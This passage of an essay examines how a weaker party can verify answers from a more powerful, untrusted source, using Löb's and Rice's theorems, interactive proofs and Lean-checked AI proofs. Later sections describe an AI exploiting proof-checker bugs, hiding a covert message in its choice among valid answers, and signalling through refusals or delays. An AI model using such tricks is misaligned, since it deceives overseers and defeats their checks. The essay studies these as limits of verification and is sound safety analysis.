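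They give no figures for either, so the recommendation depends on a guess about the senders' motives, with little evidence to support it. Certainty is also a very demanding standard, and no email attachment meets it. A receiver who accepts less can ask which parts of the message could be checked, and how much would have to run before the check was complete.

### Proving an alien program safe

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, are more pessimistic about checking. They imagine an AI on a human spacecraft meeting a more intelligent alien AI and obtaining its entire code. They argue from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, that the human AI could not prove the alien program safe.

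Let ProofSeeker be a program that searches through all possible proofs and halts only if it finds a proof of a given statement X. Let L(X) be the statement "if ProofSeeker halts, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, if L(X) is provable, then X is provable too. This is surprising, because L(X) seems to express only modest confidence in proofs. If X is "1 = 2", for example, L(X) amounts to the claim that ProofSeeker will never find a proof of X. By Löb's theorem, a system of logic that could prove this about itself could also prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

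Hein and Baxter take X to be "the alien program is safe". They hold that a prover must be at least as powerful as the program it examines, so the weaker ProofSeeker can't prove L(X). They conclude that it can't show that the program is safe.

Löb's theorem doesn't support this conclusion. It connects the provability of L(X) with the provability of X, but gives no reason to think that X is unprovable for any particular program. If ProofSeeker does find a proof that the program is safe, L(X) follows at once. The argument depends on the premise about power, which is false. Suppose an alien program runs a calculation too complex for any human to follow, and its final instruction prints the last digit of the result. If the calculation can't affect anything else, a beginner can prove that the program will print at most one digit, although nobody can predict which. Hein and Baxter are right that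 a weaker mind can't in general predict everything a stronger one will do, but a proof of safety only has to limit what the program will do.

People and machines already prove such things about useful programs. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant*, which checks every step of a proof written in it. In his talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. If astronomers could work out how an alien message was compressed, they could write their own decompression program and prove it correct instead of running the sender's.

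Rice's theorem is a more serious obstacle, but it is narrower than it sounds. Suppose a program P can't access the computer's disk, and we add an instruction at the end that erases the disk. The combined program erases the disk exactly when P finishes. A procedure that could determine, for every program, whether it would ever erase the disk could therefore also determine whether any given program would finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none have.

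The theorem rules out a procedure that always gives an answer and is always right. It allows one that sometimes returns "don't know", and a cautious receiver can refuse to run any program that gets this result. The receiver will reject some harmless programs, but that may be an acceptable loss.

The sender can also do the hard work of proving that its output is safe. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described *proof-carrying code*, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the receiver's safety rules. Finding the proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check it by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones. A mind can therefore check a proof from a much stronger one, as long as the weaker mind wrote the rules.

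### Twenty rounds with a liar

Some true claims have no known short proof, but a powerful partner may still be able to convince a sceptic of them by answering questions. One example involves networks of dots joined by lines. Two networks are *isomorphic* if you can make one look exactly like the other by moving its dots around while keeping the lines attached. A partner can easily prove that two networks are isomorphic by showing which dot goes where. It is harder to prove that they are not, because the sceptic would seem to need assurance that every possible rearrangement fails.

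In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to do it. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, shuffles its dots at random, and shows the result to the partner, whom computer scientists call the *prover*. The prover has to say which network it came from. Suppose one network is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, but a shuffled hexagon is still in one piece, so the prover can always answer correctly. With thousands of dots, the verifier might not be able to find such a difference, but a powerful enough prover could.

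If the prover is lying and the networks are really isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one is just as likely to have come from the other. The prover can only guess, however intelligent it is, and will be right half the time. A false claim survives 20 rounds with probability

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million.

This is far more efficient than testing a system by sampling its behaviour, which by the rule of three takes about 3 million clean tests to support a failure rate of one in a million. The prover also gains nothing by knowing that it is being tested, or even by knowing the whole procedure, because it can't see the verifier's coin. The guarantee depends on that randomness, so it holds whatever the prover's character and however often it lies.

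A similar method works for sums too long to add up. Suppose the prover claims that the four values of f(x, y) = x + y + xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1, add up to 6. The values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the real total is 5, but the verifier doesn't work this out. It asks the prover to sum over y only and give the result as a formula in x. The true formula is 3x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 4. To support its false claim, the prover must give a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as 4x + 1.

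The verifier now picks a random number from a large range, say 7. The liar's formula gives 29, so the liar must defend the claim that f(7, 0) and f(7, 1) add up to 29, when they really add up to 22. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so unless the verifier picks the number where they meet, the liar has replaced one false claim with another. The next round removes y in the same way. The verifier then calculates one value of f itself and almost certainly catches the lie. With 100 variables, there would be about 10^30 values to add up but only 100 rounds.

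Adi Shamir used this technique, which other researchers had developed shortly before, to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a prover can establish in such a conversation with a verifier whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than that, however long it takes. One PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The verifier can check the answer to such a problem without the enormous computing power the prover may need.

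### Help without a common language

So far we have assumed that the verifier and the prover understand each other. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, ask what happens when they don't. Bob, a human with limited computing time, wants answers to hard yes-or-no questions from Alice, an extraterrestrial with unlimited computing power. At first, he can't interpret anything she sends.

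Juba and Sudan call Alice *helpful* if there is some efficient way of talking to her that would get Bob the right answers, whatever anyone has said to her before. Bob doesn't know what that way is, so he goes through all possible *interpreters*, which are programs that turn his questions into signals and her signals into answers. He spends a limited time with each, trying to get an interactive proof of Alice's answer. A wrong interpreter produces nonsense, which fails the check, and Bob goes on to the next. When he reaches a right one, the proof succeeds. Bob can make the chance of being fooled by a bad interpreter or a dishonest Alice as small as he wants.

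This works for every problem in PSPACE. Juba and Sudan also prove that it works for nothing harder, if Alice's language could be any efficient recoding of another. For a problem outside PSPACE, whatever method Bob uses, he would go wrong with some helpful Alice. So even if Bob trusts Alice, he can learn exactly the answers he can verify, which are no more than he could learn from a partner he understood but didn't trust.

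This result is impressive because it needs no principle of charity, but Bob doesn't end up with a translation. Juba and Sudan point out that if Alice consistently swapped "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "anticlockwise", the conversation might make perfect sense to both Alice and Bob, and they count that as a success.

The cost is a much greater weakness. The number of interpreters doubles with each extra bit of length.

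| Length of the interpreter | Number of candidates | Time to try them all at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | About a thousand | 1 second |
| 20 bits | About a million | 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | About a billion | 12 days |
| 40 bits | About a trillion | 35 years |
| 60 bits | About a billion billion | 37 million years |

Thirty bits is less than four typed characters, and an interpreter for anything like a natural language would be far longer. A cleverer search won't help in general, because Alice might ignore every message that doesn't begin with a secret password, yet help anyone who knows it. Bob would then have to guess the password, and Juba and Sudan prove that he can't avoid an exponentially long search unless he wants help only with problems he could have solved efficiently alone.

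*Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2010) replies that most partners are not trying to keep strangers out. Some printers accept only files that begin with "%!PS-Adobe", but their designers meant this as an obvious convention, not a password. In the paper, the server (formerly Alice) has a probability distribution over the users it is meant to serve, and the user (formerly Bob) has a guess at that distribution. If α measures how much the two overlap, from 0 to 1, and T is the time a typical intended user needs, then the user's time grows only as some fixed power of T/α. An overlap of one part in a thousand would slow the user down considerably, but the user would not have to search through every possible interpreter.

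A user with two rival guesses can give each half the weight and lose only a constant factor. This makes the method much more practical for communication between a laptop and a printer, since people designed both. For a message from space, astronomers would again need a prior, because they would have to guess what another civilisation finds natural. A bad guess would waste their time but would not lead them to accept a false answer.

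### Sensing progress

Most of the help people want from each other goes beyond answers to yes-or-no questions. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extend the theory to goals of any kind, such as getting a printer to print a page. Besides the user and the server, their model has an environment and an imaginary referee who watches the environment and decides whether the user has achieved the goal. A server that is no cleverer than the user can still help if it can reach something the user can't, as a printer can reach the paper.

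The user can't consult the referee, so it has to rely on *sensing*, a yes-or-no test of progress that it runs on what it observes. Sensing is *safe* if it gives a no, perhaps after some delay, whenever the user is making no progress. It is *viable* if the user would always get a yes with some server. A warning light that is always on is safe but not viable, because it gives a no whichever server the user has. Removing the bulb makes it viable but unsafe, because it then never gives a no.

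Goldreich and colleagues' main theorem is that a user with good sensing can achieve its goal with any server in a class, provided that for each server some strategy would succeed and keep getting a yes from sensing. The user tries one strategy after another and drops each as soon as sensing gives a no. With an unfamiliar printer, this means trying every file format and looking at what comes out. They offer this method as proof that the goal is achievable, and as a reason for designers to let users see whether they are making progress. They don't recommend using it, since it is as slow as Bob's search.

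The theory is less reassuring about servers that could do harm. It counts an endless run as a success if the number of failures is finite, so the user can act on a wrong hypothesis and correct it later. That is sensible when a failure means a spoiled sheet of paper. But if the server is a probe that offers to move an asteroid, the first failure may leave no chance for correction, and sensing that detects it after a delay will be too late.

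Sensing also has to be safe with every server the user might meet, including one that can tamper with what the user sees. If the only pictures of the asteroid come from the probe, relying on a favourable picture still means trusting the probe. Astronomers would need their own telescope, just as Bob needs his own coin. Goldreich and colleagues also show that being able to reset the server helps, because a bad exchange then does no lasting damage, but astronomers can't reset a probe.

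### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because a proof that passes a sound check is correct whoever wrote it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the release consisted of Lean source code and a four-page note, with no paper. People then had to decide what to do with the kind of proof that Hippke and Learned had chosen eight years earlier as their example of a message too complex to handle without a computer.

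The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which took about a day. The first concerned the statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, notes that Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit his proof. Next, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw proof steps. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem proved there was exactly Mathlib's statement. Finally, several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, checked and accepted the steps.

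These last checks addressed Hippke and Learned's worry. Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, so it might do harm before anyone has checked it. The checkers read only the exported file, which lists steps and can't run anything. Somebody still had to compile the source to produce that file, which carried the same risk. But a sender could transmit the exported file instead of the source, and the receivers would then need to trust only their own checker.

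That checker is a program, so it can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding them, including in Lean's *kernel*, the small part that decides whether a proof is valid. A system that wanted credit for a false theorem could look for such a bug instead of a proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone told it to, but he and Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, partly because of this worry. Under his close supervision, Claude proved that con-leche accepts only consistent collections of proofs.

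The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still be faulty, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, along with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. Two unrelated compilers are unlikely to have the same bug, which is also why Wheeler used a second compiler against Thompson's trick.

Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, the checker Claude wrote to certify its own Riemann proof, and checkers by other people also accepted the Riemann proof. An error would have had to get past all of them, so the certification is less circular than it may seem. The proof about con-leche still assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system can prove its own consistency, so every checker depends on something that people accept without a proof from inside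 the system. Accepting that assumption takes much less trust than accepting that whoever sent the proof has good intentions.

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, less than four hours apart. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since 1979, concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to calculate certain expressions. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model discovered the proof and wrote a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's proof has about 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

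Someone who distrusts both companies and both models can still rely on these results, as Bob can rely on Alice's, but may not learn much else from them. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Cornelißen observed that nobody had yet understood it. In September, Claude agents had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to produce such a proof, compiled and checked it himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

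### What a correct answer can leave out

A checker confirms that an answer meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what the user asked for, but the specification may be wrong. A sorting program can satisfy the requirement that its output be in order by returning an empty list. Mathematicians can make the same kind of mistake. VP ≠ VNP is usually explained with two expressions formed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables, but not the permanent.

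Anthropic's theorem covers every number system of a certain kind, including those in which 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same operation there, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. The statement "the permanent is always hard" is therefore false, and the proof has to use a different expression in those systems. Lean would reject a proof of the false version, but it can't check whether a true version is the one people care about. Someone has to check that by reading the statement and its definitions, but they don't need to read the 73,000 lines.

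This gap is common in practice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, examines 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released together in October. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard counts 290 papers that came with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper had passed Lean would have wrongly believed that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture.

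Other goals have no adequate specification, because nobody can observe whether they have been met. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) separates what a user wishes for from what the user can detect. Someone may wish for a printer that will print any page correctly from now on, but can observe only the pages printed so far. The paper proves that, under certain technical conditions, a user can achieve a goal with every helpful partner only if there is a related goal that the user can verify, and achieving that related goal also achieves the original one.

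For many wishes, there is no such related goal. If a probe sends the recipe for a drug that is supposed to add 50 years to people's lives, doctors can verify its chemical formula within days but have to wait decades to find out whether it works. And if the wish is for a system that will never turn against its users, everything observed up to any given date is consistent with both a system that never will and one that will later.

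Checking a system against a specification won't catch side effects that the specification doesn't mention. A printer may print every page perfectly and also keep copies. Similarly, a proof that an alien program answers every question correctly doesn't show what else the program does while it runs. A specification can forbid particular effects, such as writing to a disk, and a proof can then rule them out. It is much harder to forbid everything that people would object to if they had thought of it, especially when the answer is a design for a machine that people will build and use.

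Even when every answer is correct and harmless in itself, the system chooses which correct answers to give. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for a staff rota that obeys all its rules, and 1,024 rotas do. All of them would pass the check, so the AI can pick one that puts a particular nurse on duty on a particular night. Since 1,024 is 2^10, its choice could also carry a ten-bit message to another system that can decode it. Similarly, a civilisation that sent us only true theorems could choose ones that lead towards a technology it wants us to build and omit ones that would warn us against it. Checking each theorem would not reveal the omission.

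The user can reduce this freedom by asking questions that have only one right answer. The hospital could number all possible rotas in advance and ask for the first one that obeys the rules. To check the reply, it would also have to verify that every earlier rota breaks a rule, and doing this directly might take far too long. But checking such a claim is a problem in PSPACE, so a powerful enough AI could prove the claim interactively. In a proof like the one about the long sum, the verifier's random numbers determine every honest reply, so the AI could choose only whether to answer and how quickly. It could still send a message by refusing some questions or answering some late.
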